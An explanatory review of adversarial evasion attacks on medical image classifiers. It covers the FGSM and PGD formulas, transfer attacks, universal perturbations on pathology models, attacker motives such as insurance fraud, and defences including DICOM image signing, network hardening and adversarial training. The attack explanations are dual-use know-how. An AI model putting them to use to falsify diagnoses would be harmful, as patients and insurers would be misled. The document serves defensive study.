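# Defending medical image classifiers against adversarial evasion: methods, assumptions and trade-offs

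## How can a change too small to see alter a classifier's diagnosis?

A medical image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes a scan or photograph of a patient and returns a probability of disease. Such programs are used to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, diabetic damage in photographs of the retina, melanoma in pictures of moles and cancer in microscope slides. As with other image classifiers, an attacker can often make them return a wrong answer with high confidence by altering the image too slightly for a person to notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and feeding it to a trained model is called an evasion attack. The attacker changes only the image, not the model's training or weights.

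The problem is older than deep learning. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces it to theoretical work in 1988 and to spam filters in 2004, and dates the discovery of an effective general method against neural networks to 2013. Some defences retrain the classifier on attacked images, and some remove image detail that could hide an attack. Others try to detect the attack from the series of queries used to build it, from instability in the classifier's answer, or from unusual activity inside the network. To judge any of these defences, readers need to know something about how the attack works and what the attacker is assumed to know.

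### From pixels to a diagnosis

A greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, is a grid of 50,176 brightness values, scaled here to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The network multiplies and adds these numbers in successive layers to produce a single score *s*. A fixed S-shaped function, *p* = 1/(1 + e^−s), converts the score into a probability, so a score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a large positive score becomes nearly 1.

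A threshold then turns the probability into a yes or a no. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual threshold of 0.5 for a single-disease classifier. For a classifier that reports on 15 conditions, it uses a separate threshold for each, tuned on held-out images. An attacker only needs to move the probability across the threshold, even if it ends up far from 0 or 1.

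An attacker can use the gradient, a tool from training, to work out how to change each pixel. Training adjusts the network's weights, the multipliers inside it, to reduce the loss, a quantity that is large when the predicted probability is far from the correct label. The gradient is a list of slopes showing how fast the loss rises or falls when each weight changes a little. The attacker instead holds the weights fixed and calculates how fast the loss would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter. A single backward pass through the network computes all 50,176 slopes, one for each pixel. The sign of each slope shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel would do more harm to the diagnosis.

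Researchers decide how much change counts as small by setting a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the largest change they assume an attacker will make. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) define this limit as a set of allowed perturbations around each image. The usual set limits how much each pixel can change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.01 allows each pixel to change by at most about 2.5 steps on the 0-to-255 grey scale of an ordinary image file.

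The budget is a stand-in for "a person does not notice", and a rough one. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, looked at attacked images side by side with the originals. At one and the same ε the change was almost invisible in retinal photographs and pathology slides and already faintly visible in chest X-rays. (The judges were the lead researchers themselves, looking at a sample. They wrote that a blinded study with medical experts would be better.)

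An attack can also exceed the budget. Pal and colleagues used an image generator to redraw the whole X-ray without limiting how much any pixel could change. The classifiers' predictions changed substantially, but clinicians read the redrawn image as they had read the original in 95.9% of cases for the single-disease classifier and 73.8% for the 15-condition one. In the remaining quarter or so of the 15-condition images, the clinicians' reading changed too. Those are hard to call adversarial examples in the strict sense, because the picture itself may now show something else. Even so, a defence's guarantee of safety within ε does not cover images made this way.

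### The two standard attacks

Nearly all the experiments on defences use one or both of two test attacks. The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Here *x* is the image, *y* its correct label, θ the weights, *L* the loss, and ∇ₓ*L* the list of slopes just described. The sign function keeps only the sign of each slope, not its size, so every pixel moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss.

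Projected gradient descent, PGD, does the same in many small steps of size α:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

After each step, the correction Π brings any pixel change that exceeds the budget back to the limit. Repeating the step matters because a real network's slopes change as the image changes. PGD recalculates the slopes at each step, whereas FGSM uses those at the starting image for the entire change of size ε.

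Mądry and colleagues gave a reason for treating PGD as the standard test. For single images from two small benchmarks, one of digits and one of everyday objects, they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. The conjecture doesn't cover other kinds of attack, and defences that spoil the gradient can make PGD perform worse than a well-designed attack would.

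### A worked example

A simple linear classifier shows why tiny changes are enough. Suppose it has one weight per pixel, each either +0.01 or −0.01. It computes its score by multiplying each pixel's value by its weight and adding up the results, plus a constant that doesn't matter here. The gradient of the score with respect to the pixels is then the list of weights.

Take an image with a score of −2.51, a probability of 0.08, so the program reports no disease. Now brighten by 0.01 every pixel that has a positive weight, and darken by 0.01 every pixel that has a negative one. Each pixel adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, which is nothing. But there are 50,176 of them and they all push the same way, so the score rises by

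$$50{,}176 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 5.02$$

and lands at +2.51. The probability is now 0.92. The diagnosis has flipped, and no pixel has moved by more than a hundredth of the brightness range. (The sum leaves out one complication: pixels that are already fully black or fully white can only move one way.)

Random noise of the same size has much less effect. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.01, the contributions are still 0.0001 each, but they mostly cancel, and their sum typically grows only with the square root of the number of pixels. The square root of 50,176 is 224, so the score moves by about 0.02 and the probability goes from 0.075 to perhaps 0.077. The worst-case change moves the score 224 times as far as the random one typically does, although both alter every pixel by the same amount. That ratio depends on the number of pixels and would be the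 same if all the weights were ten times smaller.

This puts numbers to an argument by Goodfellow and colleagues, in which the score can shift by ε·m·n, where ε is the cap on each pixel's change, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The total effect grows with n even though the cap stays the same. For a linear classifier, no change within the budget does more damage than the one FGSM produces. When they used FGSM on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, though the budget was large, at 0.25.

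Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough, because designers choose components that behave almost linearly to make training easier. Later work added that classifiers also rely on patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to a human. Whatever the full explanation, the contrast between aimed and random change also holds for deep medical classifiers. Bortsova and colleagues tested this by shuffling the FGSM perturbation for each image, so that the same pixel changes landed in random places. They measured the AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means that it ranks every pair the wrong way round). On retinal photographs, the AUC was 0.86 without an attack, 0.44 with the attack and 0.85 with the shuffled version. On pathology slides, the figures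 were 0.87, 0.56 and 0.87. The shuffled noise began to matter only when the budget was large enough for the changes to be visible, and then mainly on the retinal images.

### What the attacker knows

The worked example assumed a white-box attacker, who knows the model completely, including its weights, and can compute its gradients. NIST calls this a very strong assumption, but explains that studying it tests a system against the worst case.

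A black-box attacker, who does not have the model's weights, can send it many images and learn from the outputs. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can instead use a transfer attack, which involves training or obtaining a substitute model, using its weights to compute the attack, and then using the resulting image on the real target. This often works because models trained on the same task tend to have similar boundaries between the classes.

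NIST also defines a grey-box category for attackers with partial knowledge, such as the network's design but not its weights. Much of what medical studies call black-box belongs in this category, because the substitute model often shares its design, its training images or both with the target. Someone attacking a real hospital may know less than these studies assume.

An adaptive attacker knows both the classifier and its defence, and designs the attack to defeat both. Whether a defence can withstand such an attacker has decided most of the arguments in this field. A detector that catches ordinary PGD may do nothing against a version of PGD that is also designed to evade the detector. NIST notes a long history of published defences that looked sound against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones.

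Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that it labels correctly. Robust accuracy is only meaningful if the attack and the perturbation budget are stated. It is also an upper bound on the classifier's accuracy under the strongest possible attack at that budget. If PGD with 20 steps leaves 60% of the answers correct, a stronger attack at the same budget may leave fewer.

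### How exposed medical classifiers are

The standard demonstration in medicine is a 2018 preprint by Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. They built three classifiers on public data, all using ResNet-50, an ordinary choice at the time. The classifiers detected diabetic retinopathy serious enough to refer, collapsed lung on chest X-rays, and melanoma, with accuracies of 91.0%, 94.9% and 87.6% respectively on unaltered images. The team then attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.02.

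Robust accuracy against the white-box attacker was 0% on all three tasks. The classifiers' average confidence in their wrong answers was 100.0%, higher than on the clean images, so a clinic that sent only low-confidence cases to a doctor would have caught practically none of these errors. Robust accuracy against the transfer attacker was 0.01% on retinal photographs, 15.1% on chest X-rays and 37.9% on skin images.

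The white-box scores of zero have held up as a fair description of an undefended network of that type. The transfer figures need more careful interpretation because they apply to a well-informed attacker, who can copy much of the target's setup. The substitute was trained separately but had the same design, and the ResNet-50 in all these classifiers started from weights already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

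#### Does a smaller network help?

Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, asked whether medicine was using networks larger than its tasks require. They compared a plain five-layer network with ResNets of 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers on chest X-rays, skin images and OCT scans (cross-sections of the retina), training each network ten times on different splits of the data. All the networks had similar clean accuracy, between 95% and 97.5%. Under a white-box PGD attack on chest X-rays, the five-layer network's accuracy was 88.37%, compared with 15.07% for ResNet-8 and 0.83% for ResNet-50. On skin images, the five-layer network scored 92.63% and ResNet-50 scored 43.63%. On OCT scans, they scored 78.35% and 36.13%.

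Rodriguez and colleagues concluded from these large differences that a clinic without the expertise to defend a model should pick the smallest one that performs adequately. The evidence for this rule is weaker than the differences make it look, because they reported each dataset at the budget where the gap between the best and worst networks was widest. The scale of that budget is also unclear, because ε runs from 0.01 to 10 on images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. The unit is presumably one grey level out of 255, in which case the chest X-ray result holds for a change of a single grey level, a very mild attack.

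The five-layer network is "small" in the sense that it has few layers, but its filters are large, and its layer sizes imply roughly 8.5 million weights. It also has no skip connections, the shortcuts between layers that define a ResNet. The ResNets show no steady trend with depth. On skin images, PGD reduced accuracy to 38.17% for the 20-layer version and 43.63% for the 50-layer version. So something about the plain network helped under weak attack, but its shallow depth is only one possible reason.

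#### What makes an attack transfer

A transfer attacker doesn't need the target's weights, as a white-box attacker does, only a good enough substitute model. To measure what makes a substitute good enough, Bortsova and colleagues varied what it had in common with the target. They used 88,702 retinal photographs, 112,120 chest X-rays and 327,680 patches of lymph-node slides, with two network designs, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. Their attacker could make subtle changes to the image but could not query the target. The limit on these changes was 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or one per cent of the brightness range, as in the worked example. The figures below are AUCs averaged over FGSM and PGD, so lower values mean a more successful attack.

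| Target and substitute | Retina | Chest X-ray | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, target pre-trained on ImageNet | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack, target trained from random weights | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same design, same training images, both pre-trained | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same design, same training images, both from random weights | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same design, different training images, both from random weights | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
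| Different design, same training images, both pre-trained | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different design, different training images, both from random weights | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Attacks built on a substitute model worked much better against a target pre-trained on ImageNet when the substitute was pre-trained too. On retinal photographs, a pre-trained substitute of the same design reduced the target's AUC to 0.00, and Finlayson's group had seen similar results on retinal images in much the same set-up. Giving the substitute a different design did not protect the target, but when the substitute started from random weights, the target kept an AUC of 0.80.

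Pathology slides showed the opposite pattern, with pre-trained pairs of networks sharing fewer weaknesses than randomly initialized pairs. Bortsova and colleagues pointed out that the effect of pre-training on shared weaknesses varied with how much it helped the networks. It helped a lot on retinal images, somewhat on chest X-rays and not at all on pathology slides. Perhaps networks that benefit little from pre-training on ImageNet also retain little of what they learned from it.

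Training images also mattered. When the design was the same, a substitute trained on a separate half of the same collection did clearly less damage. Halving the substitute's data again weakened the attack further on retinal images (AUC 0.75) and slightly on chest X-rays.

Bortsova and colleagues recommend avoiding standard components by using customised designs, private training data and random starting weights, and disclosing less about how the system works, provided that performance does not suffer much. But their table shows that giving up pre-training on the retinal task lowers the AUC on ordinary patients from 0.94 to 0.86. Few clinics would accept that loss to hinder one type of attacker, especially as it would not hinder white-box attackers at all.

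Ma and colleagues had reported that white-box attacks fool medical classifiers with far smaller changes than they need for classifiers of everyday photographs. In experiments using transfer attacks with randomly initialised networks, Bortsova and colleagues observed that the change tended to become visible before the attack became very effective. But against pre-trained retinal classifiers, the kind people build in practice, transfer attacks succeeded completely with an almost imperceptible change.

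#### Transfer in newer models

These experiments used convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Many newer systems are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate every patch to every other. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, April 2026) tested four convolutional networks and three transformers on four datasets (tissue slides, skin, retina and chest X-rays), using seven attacks and five budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. Within each family, every model served in turn as the substitute and as the target, which gave 3,500 configurations. The study did not test attacks from one family on the other.

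Transfer attacks between transformers succeeded 91.1% to 93.4% of the time. Attacks between convolutional networks succeeded 72.0% to 82.4% of the time, with ResNet-50 the hardest target and Inception-v3 the easiest. The success rate barely depended on the perturbation budget, ε. For transfers between convolutional networks, it stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% as ε grew sixteenfold. Curl and colleagues concluded that success has little to do with the size or visibility of the change, and that studies should report image quality alongside success rates.

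A simpler possible explanation for the flat line is that the seven models had never learned the diagnoses, because they used ImageNet weights with no further training on medical images. The study counts any incorrect answer after the attack as a success and does not report accuracy on unaltered images. A model that is already wrong about most images will therefore show a high success rate at every budget. In Bortsova's experiments, where the classifiers had learned their task, damage grew with the budget, much as expected from the arithmetic. On pathology slides, the AUC under FGSM fell from 0.70 at the smallest budget to 0.33 at the largest.

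In the 2026 study, attacks that pooled the gradients of several substitute models succeeded 92.3% of the time, against about 81% for the others. This figure needs the same caution, because the pool held every model in the family, apparently including the target, which would mean the attack was no longer black-box. The call for more than one measure is sensible, but the numbers are weak evidence of how easily attacks spread between working medical transformers.

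Better evidence on that point comes from pathology. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained on up to millions of slides that other developers use as a base for many diagnostic tools. The researchers computed one faint pattern on a single foundation model, UNI2-h, and added it unchanged to images of colorectal tissue that had not been used to compute the pattern or train the classifiers. Accuracy on UNI2-h dropped to 12.27% in a nine-class task, about what guessing would give. The pattern also lowered the accuracy of all six other foundation models tested, although it was computed without their weights or gradients. Virchow2 fell from 97.23% to 25.52% and Prov-GigaPath from 96.42% to 48.69%.

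The clean accuracies here are known and high, so the drop is real. It was smaller, at around 20%, on slides from a different collection. Still, an attacker who could access an image before it reached the classifier would only need to add this pattern, without computing anything for the individual patient.

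## Who could alter a scan, and can that be stopped before it reaches the classifier?

To use any of these methods, an attacker needs access to the image at some point between the patient and the classifier. A hospital takes most of its own scans, sends them over its own network and stores them in its own archive, so it can try to prevent anyone from altering them. Spam filters don't have this protection, because the spammer writes the whole email. If the hospital succeeds, it has much less need for a classifier that tolerates altered images.

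### From scanner to classifier

A CT scanner or X-ray machine saves each image as a file in DICOM, the standard format for medical images. The file holds the pixels and a header that describes the patient, the machine and the examination. The machine sends the file over the hospital network to the PACS (picture archiving and communication system), where the hospital stores its images and radiologists open them. A copy also goes to the classifier, which may run on a server in the building or on one belonging to an outside company.

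An outside intruder could reach these files over the internet, over the hospital's Wi-Fi or by walking in, according to Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*. Depending on the point of entry, the intruder could get at anything from one scanner's images to every scan in the archive. In 2016 Mark Stites and Oleg Pianykh published a search of the whole internet for unprotected medical image servers. They found 2,774, of which 719 would accept a connection from anyone, according to Health Imaging's *How Secure Is That Scanner?* Surveys in 2019 and 2020 again found hundreds of exposed systems, and Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer (2020) note in *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* that the numbers rose over time. These surveys counted exposed servers, but a server that lets a stranger read images does not necessarily let the stranger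 put altered ones back.

An insider, who already has access, could alter a scan. Eichelberg and colleagues cite a study by the consultancy KPMG that put breaches and theft by employees among the most important weaknesses in healthcare data security. Imaging systems were slow to deal with this. Until 2004, the DICOM standard gave workstations no way to send the archive the identity of the user requesting an image.

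Other people submit their own images, such as a patient who photographs a mole for a skin-cancer app or a clinic that sends a scan to an insurer with its claim. They don't have to break into anything to alter an image, as Finlayson and colleagues stressed.

Hospitals also take in more images from ordinary devices than they used to. *10 Steps to Strategically Build and Implement your Enterprise Imaging System*, a 2019 white paper from two health-informatics societies, described departments that used to keep camera photographs offline but now sent them straight to the central archive. Handheld ultrasound probes that plug into a phone or tablet are a newer source of images. Departments often buy these probes without going through the hospital's security checks, according to *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*, an August 2026 review.

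### Why would anyone bother?

Finlayson and colleagues thought the main motive would be money. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and one estimate put fraud at up to $272 billion in 2011. Some providers already "upcode", which means choosing the diagnosis codes that pay best, and insurers respond by demanding test results as proof. Finlayson's group expected insurers to start requiring an algorithm to confirm certain diagnoses before they paid. A clinic could then alter scans to get paid for treating patients who weren't ill, and an insurer could alter them to avoid paying for patients who were.

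They saw a similar opportunity in drug trials. Regulators sometimes accept changes seen in medical images as evidence that a drug works, and one study had put the median revenue of a cancer drug as high as $1.67 billion four years after approval. If software reads the images, a company running a trial has a reason to bias the reading. Both scenarios were forecasts that depend on insurers or regulators letting software make the decision.

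Levy and colleagues added sabotage, extortion and queue-jumping as motives. An attacker seeking revenge or political effect might make a model miss a tumour. A criminal might tamper with an unknown number of scans and demand payment to reveal which ones. A patient might want a fracture to look slightly worse so that they get treated sooner.

Some of these schemes don't call for adversarial examples. One of Levy's cases is a person who inserts a lesion into a brain scan to support an insurance claim, and that lesion has to convince doctors as well as software. In 2019, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues demonstrated such tampering with CT-GAN, which uses deep learning to alter three-dimensional scans. Levy and colleagues note that the 2019 work also showed how easily someone could get physical access to a PACS and plant a device in its network. Mirsky and Elovici worked on both papers. Unlike CT-GAN,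 an adversarial example changes the classifier's answer without changing what the scan shows, so it is useful mainly where nobody looks at the image or where the person looking trusts the software.

Someone who can write to a hospital's archive has simpler ways to do harm than altering a scan to fool the classifier. They could delete scans, switch two patients' files or rewrite the classifier's answer, all without knowing anything about the model. Criminals do prefer simpler methods. Ransomware, which locks up files until the victim pays, accounted for an estimated 71% of the incidents that disrupted patient care in the EU in 2024, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026). In the United States, the FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches at healthcare organisations in 2025.

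Finlayson and colleagues answered one version of the objection, that a fraudster could simply send in a picture of somebody else who has the disease. Retinal photographs, X-rays and skin images are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer's software could catch a borrowed picture by comparing each new image with the patient's earlier ones and with everything already submitted. An adversarial example would pass both checks because it is a picture of the right patient. The researchers also pointed out that specialists disagree about many borderline images, so a fraudster who altered only those would be hard to catch even if an expert reviewed the images.

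This reply works only if insurers run the identity checks. It also doesn't explain why an intruder inside the archive would bother. So the objection seems right about most intruders but much weaker about submitters, who can't reach the archive or the classifier's output and can alter only their own image.

Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), said in 2026 that no published data exist on successful attacks against hospital radiology departments. He also said that such attacks have grown exponentially since 2000, but by his own account no published data could support that claim. As evidence of the threat, Levy and colleagues cite stolen and exposed records and demonstrations by researchers, but no patient whose scan somebody altered. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence of safety, since a successful adversarial example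 would look like an ordinary mistake by the software. Without such cases, though, the argument for defending against these attacks rests on incentives and laboratory results.

### How a digital signature works

Levy and colleagues want hospitals to sign their images. A digital signature lets a computer check that a file came from a particular machine and hasn't changed since. To sign a file, the scanner first runs it through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash. Changing one pixel by one grey level produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second image with the same hash.

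The scanner then transforms the hash with a private key, a secret number that never leaves the machine. It sends the result, called the signature, with the image. Before analysing the image, the classifier's computer hashes the file again, uses the scanner's public key to recover the original hash from the signature, and compares the two hashes.

In RSA, a widely used method, the keys are whole numbers. If *h* is the hash, *d* the private key, and *e* and *n* the public key, then

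$$s = h^d \bmod n, \qquad h = s^e \bmod n$$

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. Take *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, and suppose an image's hash is 4. The scanner calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33, so the signature is 16. The classifier's computer calculates 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4. That matches the hash of the image it received, so the image is intact.

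Now suppose somebody alters the image on the way and its hash becomes 5. The signature still gives 4, and the computer rejects the file. The attacker would need a signature that gives 5, and calculating one takes the private key. With numbers this small anyone could work out the key by splitting 33 into 3 × 11. Zhang, Ge and colleagues, in *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, a March 2026 draft amendment to the DICOM standard, require *n* to have at least 3,072 bits. That is about 925 decimal digits, far too many to factor by any known method on an ordinary computer. (Real systems also pad the hash before signing it.)

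A signature detects a change of a single grey level as reliably as a black square across the lungs. The perturbation budget, the way the attacker computed the change and how well they know the model therefore don't matter.

DICOM has had a place for signatures since 2001. A header section called the Digital Signatures Sequence holds the signature, the time of signing and a certificate, which is a file that identifies the signer and contains the public key. A companion section records the hash function and which parts of the file the signature covers. Zhang's draft describes two optional signatures. A "creator" signature comes from the machine that made the image, and an "authorization" signature shows that the image is still the one a technician or doctor approved.

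The certificate is meant to stop an attacker from re-signing an altered file with their own key. In an example from DCMTK, an open-source DICOM toolkit, a forger does this to a medical report while posing as the doctor who wrote it. The signature is mathematically valid, but the receiving workstation shows an error because it doesn't recognise the authority that issued the forger's certificate.

### Is a hospital network closed enough?

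Levy and colleagues recommended signing scans after attacking five published defences for medical classifiers and bypassing all of them. They concluded that researchers were trying to solve a machine learning problem with more machine learning when hospitals had a better option. In malware detection or face recognition, the attacker usually controls the input from the start, but medical images, they argued, stay inside a closed system. A hospital can encrypt the traffic and keep its software up to date to stop attackers from reaching the images. It can also sign each scan when the scanner makes it and check the signature just before the analysis.

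Early in their paper, they cite a billion exposed medical images and regular attacks on PACS, which makes the word "closed" look optimistic. In the closing discussion, they promise that after hardening "the attacker will not be able to access samples", so their argument is better read as a claim about what hospitals could achieve. Even then, Eichelberg and colleagues warn against relying on it. They observed that much of the literature on sharing medical images treats the hospital's internal network as safe, an assumption that may have been sensible twenty years earlier but no longer was.

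They recommend several layers of protection, each chosen on the assumption that another will fail. A hospital should divide its network into segments separated by firewalls and install software that detects intruders. It should limit each user's access and log who did what. Scanners and workstations should run only approved programs and have unused ports switched off. In 2020 they judged that most of these protections already existed and that hospitals mainly lacked money and follow-through. *Cybersecurity Challenges for PACS and Medical Imaging* (2020) likewise noted that many available protections were "not in common use".

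Old equipment slows this down. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that in 2013 most American hospitals were still using a list of diagnosis codes from 1978, and they expected weaknesses in medical software to last for years for the same reason. A software executive interviewed by Hardner (2026) in *Mitigating Cyber Risk* said that scanners stay in service for seven to ten years on average, and sometimes for twenty. His company sells cloud-based radiology software, and he argued that newer cloud systems are safer than old on-site machines. That may be true of the software, but an image sent to an outside company for analysis has left the closed network on which Levy's argument depends.

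Hardening still has practical advantages over any defence built into a model. The same firewalls and updates protect against ransomware and theft, which hospitals already face, and they don't reduce the classifier's accuracy on ordinary patients.

### Where signatures run out

Hospitals alter images for good reasons, but these changes can fail a signature check just as tampering does. Lossy compression, which saves space by discarding fine detail, changes the pixels and therefore the hash. Lossless compression keeps every pixel, and the header records which encoding the signer used so that the receiver can reproduce it. Even so, Zhang and colleagues warn that software may divide compressed data into different fragments along the way, which can invalidate the signature.

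Anonymisation causes similar trouble. The draft standard requires a scanner's signature to cover the pixels, the study's identifying numbers and details of the equipment. DICOM's own anonymisation rules cover some 350 header fields and make keeping the device's identity optional, so routine anonymisation can remove signed data. Most ultrasound machines also write the patient's name into the picture, and blanking it out changes signed pixels. The hospital could sign the anonymised copy afresh, but then the receiver has to trust the anonymising software instead of the scanner. If the hospital doesn't re-sign, every anonymised image in effect triggers a false alarm.

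Few scanners can digitally sign their images. Eichelberg and colleagues called this a chicken-and-egg problem, in which hospitals don't ask for signatures because their other machines can't handle them, and manufacturers don't offer them because hospitals don't ask. One proposed workaround is to put a small computer next to the scanner that signs each image as it passes, leaving only the short link between the two unprotected.

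While receivers accept both signed and unsigned images, an attacker can get an altered file through by deleting its signature. Preventing this would require receivers to refuse every unsigned image, which at present means most images. A watermark, a faint pattern hidden in the pixels, is harder to remove, but it degrades the picture and has no common standard. Eichelberg and colleagues also worried that a neural network might learn to recognise the watermark instead of the disease.

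Someone also has to manage the keys. Every scanner needs a private key and a certificate, and every receiver needs an up-to-date list of trusted certificates. Certificates expire, so this work is ongoing, and in 2020 Eichelberg and colleagues found no accepted standard for automating it in a PACS. Zhang's 2026 draft still leaves each site to decide how certificates are created and distributed. Its stated purpose is to modernise rules that allow SHA-1, an outdated hash function, and rely on a certificate format that most issuers no longer support.

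Signatures typically last a few years before advances in computing make them doubtful. This hardly matters for a classifier that reads a scan minutes after it is taken, but it matters more when software compares the scan with one from ten years ago, or when a court wants to know whether an old image is genuine. Hospitals can extend a signature's life by having an outside service certify the time of signing, though that certification also expires.

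None of these problems is fundamental, and a determined hospital could solve most of them for its own scanners. But a signature proves only that a file hasn't changed since it was signed, so it can't reveal earlier alterations. If a patient edits a photograph on a phone and uploads it, a signature added on arrival protects the edited version. A scanner's signature is more useful for insurance claims, provided that the insurer requires one and the clinic can't access the key. Zhang and colleagues note that service or installation engineers typically set up the keys, but the machine belongs to the clinic, which the insurer has reason to doubt.

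Finlayson's fraud scenarios are a problem for Levy's argument because the submitters control the image from the start, as attackers do in malware detection or face recognition. They also have the best reason to use an adversarial example instead of something cruder. For images straight from the hospital's own scanners, Levy and colleagues are probably right that signatures and a well-maintained network are the better investment. A skin-cancer app that accepts photographs from the public gets almost no protection from either, so it has to rely on the classifier or on a detector attached to it.

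### What the radiology societies recommend

The American College of Radiology (ACR) and SIIM issued joint cybersecurity guidance in August 2025, replacing a document from 2019. The white paper, *Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats* (Chen, Desjardins and colleagues, 2025), mostly recommends the kind of hardening described above. AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity* lists encryption, backups, firewalls, prompt updates, approved-program lists and trained response teams. Radiology Business' *5 takeaways from new ACR, Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine cybersecurity* reports that the white paper treats AI and cloud storage as added risks, to be reduced through encryption, vendor compliance and monitoring for adversarial threats.

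Neither summary mentions signing images, but Benoit Desjardins, a co-author of the white paper, calls for it in Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images*. He wants manufacturers to add a signature when the machine creates the image. He also wants every receiving system to check the signature and allow for a warning if it is missing or can't be verified. A warning is a sensible compromise while most scanners can't sign images, but staff who see one on nearly every image will soon stop reading it.

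In 2026 the ACR also approved a separate set of recommendations on imaging AI, again written with SIIM. They cover how a practice should choose an AI tool, test it before use and monitor its performance afterwards, according to DI Europe's *ACR Approves First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI*. The monitoring includes checks for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as scanners and patients change. These checks could detect a model that has become less accurate for everyone, but a single altered scan would barely change the averages.

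## Does training on attacked images make a classifier hard to fool?

An app that accepts photographs from strangers needs a classifier that is right about altered images as well as ordinary ones. The most direct approach is to train the network on attacked images, each paired with its correct label. In *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024) rate this method, called adversarial training, as the most effective defence for medical classifiers. It makes them much harder to fool with small changes, but it also tends to make them less accurate on unaltered images.

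### One step of the training

Ordinary training looks for weights that keep the average loss low on the images as they are. Mądry and colleagues proposed a different target:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In the formula, the "max" is the highest loss that a perturbation δ can cause on an image *x* with label *y* without changing any pixel by more than ε. The 𝔼 averages this worst-case loss over the training data *D*, and the "min" means searching for the weights θ that make the average as small as possible.

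Nobody can calculate the worst case exactly for a deep network, so PGD stands in for it. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, used batches of 64 images, a budget of 0.005 and ten PGD steps of 0.0025 each. With those settings, one training step goes like this:

1. The computer holds the weights fixed and runs the ten PGD steps on all 64 images.
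2. It then holds the pixels fixed and calculates the loss on the attacked images, using their original, correct labels. (Han's group added the loss on the clean versions too.)
3. It adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that loss, throws the attacked images away and takes the next batch.

Discarding the attacked images is important because updating the weights also changes the gradients, so the old attacks no longer show where the network is weak. PGD therefore generates a new attack on each X-ray every time it appears in training, using the network's current weights.

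The term "adversarial training" is often also used for a procedure that takes less computation, in which the developer attacks a finished network once, adds the attacked images to the training set and retrains. The new network learns to classify those images, but the developer doesn't attack it in turn to find its own weaknesses. In a comparison on breast-tissue slides, this retraining stopped 92% of the old attacks from working, but new ones were easy to find.

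### TRADES and the price of stability

In the min-max formula, clean images serve only as starting points for attacks. One way to bring them back is to mix clean and attacked images in each batch. Another is TRADES, a 2019 method by Hongyang Zhang and others, which gives developers an explicit weight to set. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, write its loss as

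$$L_{TRADES} = \mathrm{CE}(y, f(x)) + \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}\left(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta^*)\right)$$

*f*(*x*) is the network's probabilities for the clean image, and *x* + δ* is the attacked image. CE, the cross-entropy, is the usual training loss. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. The second term doesn't use the label *y* and measures only how much the probabilities change under attack. When β is 0, this is ordinary training.

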